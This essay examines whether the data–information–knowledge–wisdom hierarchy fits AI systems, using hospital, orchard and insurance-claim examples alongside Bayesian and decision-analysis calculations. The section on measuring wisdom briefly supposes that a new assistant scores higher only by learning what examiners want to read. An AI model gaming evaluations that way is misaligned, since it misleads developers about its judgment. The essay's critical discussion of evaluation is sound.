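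Ebtekar and colleagues are more optimistic about simplicity. They defend a preference for short programs, with length measured relative to the information a learner already has, and they see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this ideal. The disagreement matters for the theory of learning but not much for the hierarchy, because both sides accept that every learner needs a bias that favours some patterns over others. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the same lesson to people who try to explain the inner workings of neural networks. It uses the label "Theory-Free Ideal" for the hope that, with enough data, nobody will need to bring a theory, and calls that hope unfortunate.

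Human knowledge also enters through the data, much as Tuomi would expect. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, without endorsing it, the idea that machines find simple patterns partly because people collect and organise datasets in ways that put those patterns there. Their running example is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images that people sorted into ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. A network trained on it finds the visual patterns itself, but people chose which classes it learns to distinguish.

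A language model's training text is data in the sense that it records which words people wrote. But those words include universal statements, instructions, explanations and moral arguments, so a model that learns from them doesn't start at the bottom of the hierarchy. It may encounter the sentence "All rattlesnakes are dangerous" many times in training, along with explanations of venom and advice on where to step. It also encounters false generalisations, so it has to learn which generalisations to rely on.

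*You want to survive the data deluge?* (Diamant, 2016) argued that machines could never learn meaning from data, and that somebody outside the system would always have to give it to them. Diamant's evidence included our ability to read a word in any typeface, which neural networks now easily learn from examples. As a forecast of what machine learning could do, the paper has held up poorly. Diamant might answer that people did give machines meaning, in the form of several centuries of human writing.

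A more revealing test uses data that nobody has annotated with explanations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets, and it predicted orbits very accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point, to see whether it would extend them as Newton's mechanics requires. It didn't, and the law that best described its force predictions was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens (units of training data), and investigates whether the model's built-in assumptions are responsible.

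In Ackoff's terms, the model could answer "where will the planet be?" but came no closer to answering "why?". The experiment used a small model on one problem, so it doesn't set a limit on what AI can discover. It does show that predictions can become more accurate without any gain in understanding, contrary to what the pyramid suggests. A large language model can state Newton's law, but it was trained on text written after Newton that already contains the law.

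### More data for the hospital assistant

A million more patient records would make the hospital assistant's survival figure more precise, but they wouldn't give it a reason to withhold the figure. Transcripts of a million bedside conversations would be more useful, because they would contain many examples of tact. But a system trained only to predict what clinicians say will learn what they usually say, and clinicians sometimes blurt out the figure too. To teach it the better responses, somebody has to mark which ones are better or decide which clinicians it should imitate. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people generally give a predictive model its problem, its training data and its measure of success. The assistant's developers would have to build their own view of good judgment into the measure of success, because more data won't provide that view,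 though it can help a great deal once they have one.

Needing prior assumptions doesn't rule out wisdom in machines, since people need them just as much and can still be wise. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their counting argument to evolution by imagining a population of creatures in which every possible behaviour is equally common. After three days of harsh selection, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day's challenge. Real creatures do better because evolution never began with such an even mixture.

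Machines also don't have to work upwards from data. King's team built Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes. Adam started with background knowledge and rival hypotheses written in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and updated its probabilities from the results. It made new discoveries this way. Frické recommends the same order, with a question directing the search for data. But Adam could get evidence against a wrong hypothesis about a gene from an experiment, while the grower has no comparable experiment to show how much the village's washing water should count against the fruit.

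## Does wisdom belong on the same scale as data and knowledge?

Ackoff would probably have expected the grower's difficulty, because his own account separates wisdom from the four levels below it. He ranked all five levels by value, but only wisdom serves what he called effectiveness (doing the right things), while the rest serve efficiency (doing things right). If wisdom serves a different purpose from the lower levels, a system could keep improving at those levels without becoming any wiser.

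### Getting better at the wrong thing

Ackoff explained the break by distinguishing reformations, which change how an organisation pursues its objectives, from transformations, which change the objectives themselves. Correcting a mistake helps when the objective is good but does further damage when the objective is bad, so he preferred pursuing a good objective badly to pursuing a bad one well.

Suppose that every 1,000 litres pumped from the low well harms the neighbours by 2 units more than it benefits the grower. A new pump that moves three times as much water in an hour would triple the hourly net loss. If the water came from a full reservoir and each 1,000 litres brought a net gain of 2 units, the same pump would triple the hourly gain. The objective determines whether greater efficiency multiplies a gain or a loss, so a scale on which every step up adds value can't represent how the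 two are related.

Ackoff's preference is too sweeping because it depends on having time to correct mistakes. A surgeon who chooses the right operation but botches it may not get a second attempt.

Ackoff also thought that errors of omission, such as IBM's neglect of small computers, usually do more harm than errors of commission, and he complained that accounting systems record only errors of commission. Some failures of wisdom therefore leave no data. The orchard's records, for example, would show that the grower opened a valve on the wrong day, but not that the grower never phoned the neighbours.

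The division is less clear than the slides suggest. Efficiency compares what we get with what we use, and somebody has to decide what to count. One irrigation schedule may yield the most fruit per litre of water, and another the most fruit per hour of the grower's work. We can't say which is more efficient until we decide whether to measure by water or by labour, so judgments of value begin well below the top of the pyramid. Ackoff's distinction works better as one between two questions, how to reach an objective and whether to pursue it, than as one between levels.

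### One set of facts, two right choices

A medical decision shows how far facts can help settle what to pursue. Suppose a patient recovering from pneumonia can either go home tonight or stay in hospital for three more nights. The patient counts the stay as a certain loss of 5 units on their own scale of how bad things are. Going home carries an 8% chance of a relapse, which the patient would count as a loss of *L* units. For simplicity, assume that staying in hospital removes this risk entirely.

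The expected loss from going home is the chance of a relapse multiplied by its cost. Going home is better if

0.08 × *L* < 5, which means *L* < 62.5.

Two patients with the same X-ray, test results and 8% risk of relapse can need different advice from their doctor. One thinks of a relapse as a miserable fortnight and rates it at 40 units. Going home has an expected loss of 3.2 units, which is less than the 5 units for staying, so this patient should go. The other remembers a night of struggling for breath and rates a relapse at 100 units. Going home now has an expected loss of 8 units, so this patient should stay.

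Only the ratio matters, so the size of the units makes no difference. Going home is better for anyone who thinks a relapse is less than 12.5 times as bad as the three nights.

Medical facts still matter a good deal, as we can see by changing the risk.

| Chance of relapse at home | Going home is better if *L* is below | Patient who rates a relapse at 40 | Patient who rates a relapse at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
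| 4% | 125 | Go home | Go home |
| 8% | 62.5 | Go home | Stay |
| 15% | 33.3 | Stay | Stay |

The two patients should choose differently only when the risk is between 5% and 12.5%. If a blood test showed that the risk was 4%, both should make the same choice. But if the test moved the estimate from 8% to 7%, their choices would still depend on *L*, which no blood test measures.

How much a patient minds something is also a fact, and an assistant could sensibly find it out by asking what risk of relapse the patient would just accept to avoid the three nights. An answer of 5% implies that *L* is 100, because 0.05 × 100 = 5. But the assistant also needs the premise that the patient's own ratings should decide the matter, which it can't get from any measurement of the patient. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he objected to writers who moved from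 what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step.

Hardly anyone disputes that premise for a competent adult in hospital, so it is easy to overlook, but people would dispute it in the case of the well. The grower and the villagers could all rate their own losses, but somebody would still have to decide how ten units on the grower's private scale compare with ten on a villager's. Even the patient's choice becomes harder if a daughter will have to do the nursing at home.

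### Ackoff's case against wise machines

In his 1988 address, Ackoff argued that machines would never be wise because values are personal. Frické quotes the main steps of the argument: wisdom adds value, adding value takes judgment, "the value of an act is never independent of the actor", and ethical and aesthetic values are "unique and personal". *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2023) quotes Ackoff's contrast of wisdom with efficiency and understanding, which rest on a logic that people can in principle specify and therefore program. Ethics, he thought, depends on how people reach a decision, "on process, not product", so people would never be able to hand wisdom over to automata.

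The contrast with logic doesn't support that conclusion. We can program what we can fully specify, but Ackoff's argument depends on a different claim, that we can't automate what we can't fully specify. Machine learning has refuted this claim, since neural networks learn skills such as reading handwriting without anyone writing down the rules.

The claim about the actor is true of some acts. An apology means more from the surgeon who made the mistake than from a stranger, and a family might reasonably feel cheated if they learned that software wrote it. But a warning that the well is low is equally useful whoever gives it, so "never" is too strong.

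The two patients support Ackoff's claim that values are personal, but it doesn't follow that machines can't weigh them. A doctor who shares none of a patient's feelings about hospitals can still give good advice by asking about those feelings and taking the answer seriously. Once we know *L*, a pocket calculator can do the weighing with one multiplication and one comparison.

Ackoff would need a further premise to reach his conclusion, perhaps that nobody can judge how much a loss matters without being able to suffer one. This is somewhat plausible, since a doctor who has never spent a night on a ward as a patient may well underestimate how bad three nights are. But the premise is a claim about accuracy, so we could test it by comparing a system's estimates of *L* with patients' own.

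Ackoff didn't treat values as wholly personal either. He could offer omnicompetence, the ability to satisfy desires, as an ideal for everyone because it is useful whatever a person wants. A machine that doesn't share people's desires could still estimate whether a decision leaves them more or less able to get what they want.

His remark about process is harder to answer. Ackoff describes a project in which he and colleagues from Mexican universities and a government agency offered a remote Indigenous village a substantial sum for its development. The villagers had to decide how to spend it, and the team could veto a decision only if they had not made it democratically or it did not involve development. After several attempts at town meetings, the villagers learned to decide democratically. An outsider who understood their values perfectly might have picked the same projects, but the villagers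 would not have learned to choose for themselves.

This is a good reason for management consultants and machines alike not to make other people's decisions for them. An AI system could instead explain the options to the patient and let the patient choose.

The veto is also relevant to specification because the team could apply it without sharing the villagers' values. Two observers would often agree on whether a meeting had taken place and who had voted, but they would have more trouble agreeing on what counts as development. A fair meeting can still end in a foolish decision, so checking the procedure rules out only some bad outcomes.

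### Taking wisdom off the pyramid

Even if Ackoff was wrong about machines, wisdom may still not belong with the other levels. Frické reads him as placing it outside the system, where it connects the lower levels to human beings and their actions. Hoppe, Seising and colleagues (2011), in *Wisdom*, surveyed definitions from computer science and other fields to find out whether the term was any use to information science. They suggested removing it from the hierarchy. According to Frické, they found these common features:

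- Wisdom needs a special kind of knowledge, though few definitions describe it.
- It involves controlled emotion, and is neither purely rational nor purely emotional.
- Wise solutions are often creative.
- People usually call behaviour wise, seldom a person, and never a mere fact.
- Whether behaviour is wise depends on the situation, the observer and the period.
- Wisdom is a peak performance that takes a great deal of experience and probably age.

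Hoppe and colleagues gave two reasons for removing wisdom from the hierarchy: the concept is imprecise, and wisdom is a different kind of thing from data, information and knowledge.

Fuzziness alone is a poor reason to keep wisdom off the scale, since "hot" is a fuzzy word and still fits on a temperature scale. Hoppe and colleagues themselves propose modeling wisdom with fuzzy sets, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. The grower's decision to water only the youngest trees might belong to the set of wise decisions to degree 0.7. We could then record that one decision is wiser than another, but somebody would have to choose these numbers, and choosing them takes the same judgment that we wanted the model to describe.

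A better reason to take wisdom off the scale is that it differs in kind. The median survival time for pancreatic cancer is the same information whether it appears in a textbook or an assistant unwisely gives it at the bedside. Wisdom in this sense is a quality of what somebody does with information, so it can't be another item in the same series. However, if we apply this argument strictly, it also excludes knowledge as Ackoff defines it, because know-how isn't a fact either. Only data and information would remain.

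Some of the features would also make bad requirements. The better reply in the hospital room was neither creative nor a peak performance, since any tactful nurse could have given it.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, by contrast, treated wisdom as knowledge of many kinds. Frické quotes his 1989 list of what a wise person needs to know. It includes life's most important goals and values, how to reach them without sacrificing too much, and when one has achieved enough. A wise person also needs to know what dangers threaten these goals and how to recognise and avoid them, what different kinds of people are like, what isn't feasible, which limits are unavoidable and how to accept them, and how varied and stubborn facts, institutions and human nature can be. The list also includes what is appropriate when, when to take the long view, what things are truly worth, what one's real motives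 are, how to improve oneself and one's relationships, and how to cope with tragedies, dilemmas and the major good things in life.

Much of this is ordinary knowledge, and a system could learn about dangers, institutions and human motives from what people have written. But judging what is "too great a cost" or "enough" requires a standard of value, much as the patient's choice requires *L*. Nozick's wording implies that there are facts about what things are truly worth. If there are, knowing them might belong on the same scale as other knowledge after all, but philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Even if they do, weather stations and blood tests don't record them, so the hierarchy still lacks a way to reach them from data.

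A developer could use the list to plan what to test. It is less useful for grading the answers, because "how to tell what is appropriate when" names contextual judgment without describing it. Psychologists of wisdom have tried to describe it in more detail. Knowledge may also not be enough for wisdom, since Frické adds that a wise person must act on it. For example, a doctor may know how much a patient dreads a relapse but ignore this and send the patient home to free a bed.

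### The wise door

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen keep wisdom at the top of the hierarchy and argue that computers can reach it. They define wisdom as applying knowledge correctly, through effective behaviour that aims to create practical and ethical value.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's formal definition of wisdom starts from two theories, one covering what an agent can know and infer about its domain and the other containing the ethical principles it must obey. An agent is wise if it meets a specification, based on these theories, that fixes what it should do in every situation and always leads it to create value of both kinds. How the agent works inside doesn't matter, so it doesn't need to be conscious or even intelligent. They accept that an automatic door can be wise on this definition if it opens whenever somebody needs it to and never closes on anyone.

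The ethical theory is a bigger problem than the oddity of calling a door wise. In the hospital case, the theory would have to include the rule that the patient's ratings decide, and in the well case it would need a way to compare the grower's losses with the village's. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen acknowledge that an agent with too simple a theory may behave foolishly, and they call this a design flaw. But their definition requires only that some suitable pair of theories exists, so, taken literally, it would count almost any agent as wise under a sufficiently permissive ethical theory. Developers who wanted to use the definition to find out what good judgment is would first have to write the answer into the theory.

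Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also use an earlier result of theirs to show that no general algorithm can determine whether any given agent is wise. They conclude that builders must guarantee wisdom by design. The result concerns all possible agents, much like the proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. An engineer can still prove that one particular door never closes on anyone, and a developer can still test an assistant on a thousand cases.

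Wiedermann and van Leeuwen think language models already show some wisdom, but they call this wisdom, like the models' intelligence, "illusory" because the models are connected to the world only indirectly. A model extracts meaning from patterns in text written by people who had perceived the world and acted in it.

This label conflicts with their definition. If an agent's inner workings don't matter, it shouldn't matter that a model learned about the world through text. By that definition, a model that behaved well in every situation would have wisdom as real as the door's.

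They recommend that a doubtful user ask the model for an explanation and for alternative arguments, to find out whether its wisdom is illusory or well founded. The alternative arguments are useful because the user can assess them independently. An explanation is weaker evidence, since a model that can give fluent bad advice can also defend it fluently. They also warn that users who don't ask thoroughly enough will learn little or get a wrong answer. But the daughter in the hospital room had no reason to write a thorough prompt, and a wise assistant would have noticed what mattered without one.

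When Wiedermann and van Leeuwen wrote in July 2023, most people used language models by typing a question and reading the reply. Models now also interpret images and speech, reason at length before answering, and work as agents that search for information, run software and carry out long tasks. This weakens the case for calling their wisdom illusory, because an agent that acts and observes the results has a connection to the world beyond other people's writing. The prompt also matters less, since an agent can ask the patient questions or check the records itself.

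These advances don't close the gap between facts and values. A better model might estimate the risk of relapse at 7.6% instead of 8% and be better at finding out how much the patient fears a relapse, but it would still need a rule about whose ratings count. The rule matters more when a system can act on its own conclusions. An agent that controls the irrigation pump could empty the well overnight, whereas a grower who only gets advice from an assistant has time to consider the village.

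## Can the levels be measured in an AI system?

Developers who have settled whose interests count still need a way to tell whether a system is getting wiser. Ackoff gave each level a share of the average mind, from 40% for data down to virtually none for wisdom, but he didn't explain what these are percentages of. His figures therefore don't show how to measure the levels.

Suppose the grower's notebook contains the 31 temperatures from July, their average, the irrigation rule and an explanation of how leaves lose water. If we count entries, 31 of the 34 are data, or 91%. The temperatures take up 31 words, the average 7, the rule 10 and the explanation 52. If we count words instead, data fall to 31%, and understanding, in the form of the explanation, rises to 52%.

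The percentages also conflict with Ackoff's remark, which Bernstein quotes alongside them, that each category includes those below it. If information literally includes data, it can't take up a smaller share of the mind than data does.

Jennex's upside-down pyramid reverses the order of quantities. In *Big Data, the Internet of Things, and the Revised Knowledge Pyramid*, Jennex (2017) recalls that the 2013 version, written with Bartczak, proposed that there is more knowledge than data. The notebook fits Ackoff's order if we count entries, but the reverse order if we count words and treat the explanation as knowledge.

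The levels are harder to separate in an AI system than in a notebook. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and the same weight may help it recall a temperature, apply a rule and phrase an apology.

Developers could measure a system's performance instead of its contents, but this would involve three separate tasks. They would have to sort test questions by level, so that assessors agree on which call for information and which call for wisdom. They would have to score the system's answers at each level. They would also need evidence from outside the test that systems with higher wisdom scores make better decisions. Developers could easily complete one of these tasks and assume they had completed the others.

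### Measuring the change

In *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation*, Fulbright (2022) groups data, information and knowledge as "information stock" and treats a cognitive process as anything that transforms this stock. Fulbright then tries to measure the process by comparing the stock before and after it.

Entropy, the obvious measure from Shannon's information theory, gives the wrong answer even for sorting a list, as Fulbright points out. It depends on how unpredictable the symbols in a message are, so a list in alphabetical order counts as containing less information than a shuffled one, even though it is more useful.

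Fulbright therefore builds on a theory by Vigo about how easily people learn a category from examples. It gives a set of items *F* a structural complexity of

ψ(*F*) = |*F*| × e^(−*k*Φ²),

where |*F*| is the number of items, Φ measures how regular the set is, and *k* adjusts for how many features the items have. A larger set is harder to learn and a more regular one is easier. According to Fulbright, Vigo's formulas agree with the results of trials on people.

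When a process turns *F* into *F*′, Fulbright defines its cognitive gain as

*G* = (ψ(*F*′) − ψ(*F*)) / ψ(*F*)

and its cognitive work as

*W* = |ψ(output) − ψ(input)| + ψ(lost),

where the last term covers intermediate results that the process deletes along the way.

Suppose eight records have no regularity, so Φ = 0 and ψ = 8. A program selects four that follow a pattern strong enough to make the exponential factor 1/2. The complexity is now 4 × 1/2 = 2. The gain is (2 − 8)/8 = −0.75, and the work is 6 if the program deleted no intermediate results.

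A negative gain means that the concept has become easier to learn, so a program that muddles things gets a positive score. Cognitive work measures only the size of the change, so a program that turned an orderly set with a complexity of 2 into a jumble with a complexity of 8 would also do 6 units of work.

Fulbright then divides the machine's work by the person's to get an augmentation factor. If an assistant does 6 units of work and a doctor does 2, the factor is 3. Fulbright expects the factor to rise above 1 as machines take over more of the thinking. But an assistant could also raise it above 1 by scrambling the patient's records.

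Fulbright acknowledges that no metric in the paper measures how valuable a set of examples is. A set about pizza toppings can be as regular as one that identifies a patient's cancer. The metrics also don't distinguish easy thinking, such as recalling a fact, from hard thinking, such as critiquing an argument. Fulbright concludes that researchers will need a family of metrics, including some for importance and emotional effect.

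The formulas therefore don't do any of the three jobs at the level of wisdom. They also require a well-defined category as input, and the daughter's message from the hospital room isn't one.

### Adding purpose

Yucong Duan, a computer scientist at Hainan University in China, and colleagues have applied the levels to language models. They add purpose as a fifth level, which makes the acronym DIKWP. Mei and Duan (2025) formally define each level in *Bidirectional Semantic Communication Between Humans and Machines*.

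| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Items that share the same value of an attribute | A red ball, a red car and a red flower |
| Information | Pairs of items that differ in some attribute | The red ball as against the red car |
| Knowledge | A network that links information into a complete concept | The colour, shape and other features of a ball |
| Wisdom | Distinctions that a "human decision function" selects for ethical or practical reasons | Safety as against danger |
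| Purpose | An input paired with an intended output | Seeing the ball, then playing with it |

A programmer could implement the first two definitions fairly easily. The definition of wisdom is WIS = *H*(INF), where INF is information and *H* is the human decision function. Mei and Duan don't specify how *H* decides which distinctions matter, which is what developers wanted to find out. The formula also skips the knowledge level, so a system could be wise by this definition without reaching that level.

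In Mei and Duan's worked example, an infant learns to tell a red ball from a balloon. The infant's wisdom consists of yes-or-no answers to five questions: whether the object is suitable for play, dangerous when it rolls, safe to chew, liable to explode and able to float. They give the difference between the two objects as 4, although the answers they list differ in only three places. More importantly, whether a ball floats is a fact that anyone can check by putting it in water.

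Mei and Duan's medical example has a similar problem. A parent wants antibiotics for a child with a sore throat, but the doctor first wants to know whether the infection is bacterial. The tables that break down this disagreement list "cure (antibiotic)" as information in one row and wisdom in another. Mei and Duan could answer, as Ackoff might, that an item's level depends on its use. Assessors would then need a rule for identifying the use, and Mei and Duan report no check on whether two people would sort the same statements the same way.

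For their experiments, they collected much more material: 1,345 dialogue records from a hospital's paediatric department, including 620 conversations with some miscommunication. They then ran seven language models with and without their method, DIKWP-AC. (AC stands for artificial consciousness, by which they mean AI that also takes on a purpose.) GPT-4 scored the results out of ten. With the method, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 points, and their interpretability, meaning how clearly they explained the points in dispute, rose by 1.5.

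So the method mainly improved the explanations. With it, one medical model, Med-PaLM 2, matched the human experts' interpretability score of 9.5, but its accuracy was 7.8, compared with 9.8 for the experts. A parent might find its reply as clear as an expert's but have less reason to rely on it.

As a second measure of accuracy, Mei and Duan used BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the short runs of words an answer shares with a reference text. With the method, the score of a model called MedGPT rose from 67.2 to 89.9. But shared words are a poor guide to medical meaning. Suppose the reference is "do not give the child antibiotics today" and a model answers "give the child antibiotics today". Every run of words in the answer also appears in the reference, so the answer loses points only for being shorter and still scores 67 out of 100.

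None of these scores belongs to a particular level. Mei and Duan come closer with a grid of the 25 possible conversions between levels, such as data to wisdom. Each cell names GPT, a doctor or their own method, apparently as the best performer. Their method is named in 11 cells, the doctor in 9 and GPT in 5. Their method gets the cell for converting wisdom to wisdom, although its answer means the same as GPT's. For the input "pain on both sides", GPT's answer is that somebody needs to specify the exact location, and the method's answer is that the location is too vague.

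A more informative table shows where the method resolved conflicts and gaps in the sore-throat case. It mostly succeeded with data and information. At the wisdom level, the parent believed that antibiotics would cure the child, while the doctor believed that treatment should fit the child's condition. Mei and Duan mark this conflict as a failure for their method, both at the first consultation and after the child got worse.

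### The 2026 versions

Two papers from Hainan University extended the framework in 2026. One of them, *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI*, combines the 25 conversions with TRIZ, a method that engineers use to find inventive solutions. It compares this combination with a standard language model in qualitative case studies and leaves quantitative benchmarks for later. It also changes the definitions. Data were items with a shared attribute in the 2025 version and are now raw facts or sensory inputs, so a single temperature reading would count as data without first needing an attribute that puts it in a set. Wisdom is now "higher-order insight", such as ethical or social understanding.

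*DIKWP+BUG Architecture for Purpose-Aware Cognitive Computing* (Guo and Duan, 2026) reports results from simulations of city management, autonomous driving and medical triage. ("BUG" is their label for a theory of how a system copes with incomplete evidence and misplaced confidence.) Compared with the baselines they chose, their prototype raised triage accuracy from 85% to 92% and cut the delay between perception and action from 340 to 120 milliseconds. It had no collisions, while the baseline had them in about two of ten runs. The collision result could easily be luck, because if each system made ten runs with the same underlying risk and there were two collisions in total, both would happen in the baseline's runs about 24% of the time.

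Guo and Duan describe their results as initial evidence of feasibility and don't claim to have built a conscious machine. They leave statistical benchmarking, hardware prototypes, real-world validation and matched-compute ablation to future work. In a matched-compute ablation, researchers remove one component of a system at a time, keep the computing power equal, and measure how its performance changes. Without this test, we can't tell whether the extra seven points of triage accuracy came from the component that handles wisdom or from another one.

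### Where engineers can use the levels

The lower levels are more useful as labels for the stages of a machine. Beddar-Wiesing and Bieshaar (2020), in *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion*, use an adapted DIKW hierarchy to classify methods of sensor fusion, which combine input from several sensors. In their example, a set of cameras tracks a pedestrian at a crossroads and predicts where the pedestrian will be next. The system can combine:

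- the images themselves, to reduce noise (data)
- estimates of the pedestrian's location and velocity (information)
- models of how pedestrians behave (knowledge)
- the predictions based on each camera's images (decisions)

Engineers can easily agree on how to sort these because each stage has a different kind of input. For example, a grid of pixels differs from a velocity under any definition of information. Sorting is also useful in practice because the kind of input limits which algorithms will work.

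Engineers can also score the stages by checking where the pedestrian actually went. Suppose two cameras each locate the pedestrian with a typical error of 20 cm. If their errors are independent, averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error to about 14 cm. So the levels here pass the tests of agreement and trainability, at least below wisdom.

Wisdom, the top level, can also be measured, but only because Beddar-Wiesing and Bieshaar interpret it as decisions, which include classifications and predictions. By that definition, "The pedestrian will step off the kerb" counts as wisdom. A camera can show a second later whether that prediction was right, but it can't show how long the traffic ought to wait for somebody who walks slowly.

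*A DIKW Paradigm to Cognitive Engineering* (Mishra, 2018) uses the levels to plan a brain-inspired system. A program turns data into information by attaching a label such as "flower" to a block of pixels, a task already well studied at the time. It turns information into knowledge by linking the labels, which Mishra expected to become feasible within a few years. That forecast has held up well, since language models now link concepts and make plans across many subjects.

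Mishra knew of no work that tried to derive wisdom from knowledge, and found hardly any proper definition of wisdom. The design therefore replaces wisdom with "wish" or "desire", which starts the planning. An engineer might well need such a component, but it isn't wisdom, since the grower's wish for water also starts a plan, and that plan may empty the village's well.

### From scores to judgment

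Some tests don't measure the hierarchy, though they sound as if they do. Liu, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Derive High-Level Cognition*, gave models the commentary from football matches and asked them to identify each team's style of play. The task goes from "low-level" events to "high-level" conclusions, but the paper neither uses nor cites the DIKW hierarchy. One of the conclusions is that a team had a lot of possession in its opponent's half, which Ackoff would probably have called information because it describes what happened.

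Suppose the developers of the hospital assistant wrote a test of 200 questions, and assessors largely agreed on which level each question tested. The new version of the assistant answers 90% of the wisdom questions correctly, compared with 80% for the old one. The developers still don't know whether the new version has better judgment.

To find out, the developers could give the old and new versions the same 100 fresh bedside conversations and ask experienced nurses to choose the better reply in each, without telling them which version wrote it. If the nurses preferred the old version in 65 of the 100, the developers would have good reason to distrust the wisdom questions, because the new version might only have become better at recognising what an examiner wants to read.

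The developers would also have needed an answer key to mark the wisdom questions, and the hierarchy's definition of wisdom doesn't supply one.

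## Do versions that replace levels with functions give usable distinctions?

Developers who can't agree which level a test question belongs to could sort tasks instead of content. Making a decision involves several tasks, such as observing, predicting and choosing, and people can usually tell these apart even when they argue over what counts as information. Some revised versions of the hierarchy therefore attach the old names to tasks, or functions. (Others keep the levels and only rearrange them. For example, Van Meter (2020), in *Revising the DIKW Pyramid and the Real Relationship Between Data, Information, Knowledge, and Wisdom*, redraws the pyramid as a Venn diagram.)

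The most detailed version for AI is in *From Data to Wisdom: Rethinking AI Through an Epistemic Lens* (Eduardo, 2026), which redefines each of Ackoff's five categories as a function.

| Name | Function | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Observation | What was observed? |
| Information | Contextual interpretation | What do the observations mean? |
| Knowledge | Modelling and prediction | What do the models represent or predict? |
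| Understanding | Critical appraisal | How reliable are the outputs and interpretations? |
| Wisdom | Informed judgment | What action is justified? |

The functions have no fixed order. In Eduardo's examples, a scientist may begin with a surprising observation, a policymaker with a decision and a statistician with an existing model, and each can then move back and forth between functions. This avoids Frické's logical objection, because nobody has to derive a prediction from observations alone. It also allows for Tuomi's point that knowledge shapes which data people collect.

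### A bill for $1,200

Eduardo works through the case of a health insurer that uses an AI agent to help review medical claims. A scanned invoice appears to describe a procedure for which the insurer normally allows $400, but the clinic has billed $1,200.

The agent's data include the scanned image and the text a program extracted from it. The agent needs to keep the two apart because the extracted text may contain errors. To interpret the data, it has to work out which procedure the invoice describes, whether the patient had cover on that date, and whether $1,200 is the amount billed or the amount the insurer would repay. It then uses models and rules to propose a billing code, look up the allowed price and estimate whether the claim needs investigating. In this case, it flags the claim as an anomaly.

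The flag means that the price is unusual. Whether the flag is reliable is a separate question, which requires ruling out several innocent explanations. The clinic may have performed a different procedure, have no contract with the insurer, or have billed for several units, since three units at $400 come to $1,200. The extraction program may also have misread the amount. Eduardo notes that older extraction programs tend to produce visibly garbled text, while newer ones built on vision-language models can produce fluent words or values that aren't in the document.

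Errors can also build up from step to step. If the agent takes five steps, each correct 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be correct only about 90% of the time. So the insurer has to test the whole sequence as well as each step.

Even when a flag is reliable, the insurer still has to decide what to do. In Eduardo's design, the agent may ask for missing documents, recommend a code, propose an amount or send the case to a specialist. It is not allowed to reject the claim or accuse the clinic of fraud. Those decisions stay with people who have the authority to make them, and the patient can appeal.

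Keeping the three questions separate guards against the easily automated mistake of assuming that an unusual case is fraudulent and that a fraudulent case should be rejected.

### The claim in Bayesian terms

Eduardo also maps the functions onto Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. We can illustrate the mapping with the $1,200 claim and some invented figures.

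Let *y* be what the insurer observed, a bill for triple the usual price. Let *θ* (theta) be what it wants to know, whether the clinic overbilled. *M* is the model, meaning all the assumptions behind the calculation, and a vertical bar means "given".

The prior, *p*(*θ* | *M*), is the probability of overbilling before anyone looks at the price. Suppose it is 2%. The likelihood, *p*(*y* | *θ*, *M*), is the probability of a triple price if a given answer about *θ* is correct. Suppose that 50% of overbilled claims have a triple price, but only 1% of correct ones do. Bayes' theorem combines these into the posterior, the probability of overbilling now that we know the price:

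*p*(*θ* | *y*, *M*) = *p*(*y* | *θ*, *M*) × *p*(*θ* | *M*) / *p*(*y* | *M*).

The denominator, *p*(*y* | *M*), is the probability of a triple price across all claims. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 are overbilled, and 100 of those have a triple price. The other 9,800 are correct, and 98 of those also have a triple price. The posterior probability of overbilling is therefore 100/198, or about 51%.

Posterior prediction uses this result to forecast a new observation, *ỹ*. Suppose the insurer asks for the medical record and wants to know whether it will arrive within a week. The general formula is

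*p*(*ỹ* | *y*, *M*) = ∫ *p*(*ỹ* | *θ*, *M*) *p*(*θ* | *y*, *M*) d*θ*,

where the integral averages the forecast over every possible value of *θ*, weighted by the posterior. There are only two possibilities here, so the integral becomes a sum. If clinics send the record within a week for 90% of correct claims and 40% of overbilled ones, the chance is 0.495 × 0.9 + 0.505 × 0.4, or about 65%.

In Eduardo's mapping, the observed price is data, the likelihood *p*(*y* | *θ*, *M*) helps turn it into information by giving it context, and the prior and posterior represent knowledge. But the likelihood expression also counts as knowledge when it describes which prices the model predicts in general. Eduardo treats these as two uses of one expression. That is reasonable, but it means an assessor still can't classify an item without knowing what someone is using it for.

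Model checking belongs to understanding. The invented figures imply that about 198 claims in every 10,000 will have a triple price. If the insurer counts 600, at least one assumption is wrong. Perhaps the 1% figure came only from clinics that have a contract with the insurer, while 10% of correct claims from other clinics have a triple price. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of overbilling at those other clinics is about 9% rather than 51%. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer for each set of assumptions, so somebody has to question the assumptions to know which answer to use.

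### Why the cheapest action may not be wise

Decision analysis compares actions by their expected utility or, equivalently, their expected loss, as in the pneumonia example. Suppose the clinic has a contract, so the 51% estimate applies. Paying an overbilled claim wastes $800. Rejecting a correct one costs the insurer $100 to handle the appeal. Asking for the record costs $60 in staff time and, for simplicity, always reveals whether the claim was overbilled.

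These losses include only the insurer's own costs. The insurer could also count the harm to a patient, say $1,200 for a wrongful rejection and $40 for the delay while it waits for the record.

| Action | Expected loss, insurer's costs only | Expected loss, patient's costs included |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | $404 | $404 |
| Reject | $49 | $643 |
| Ask for the record | $60 | $100 |

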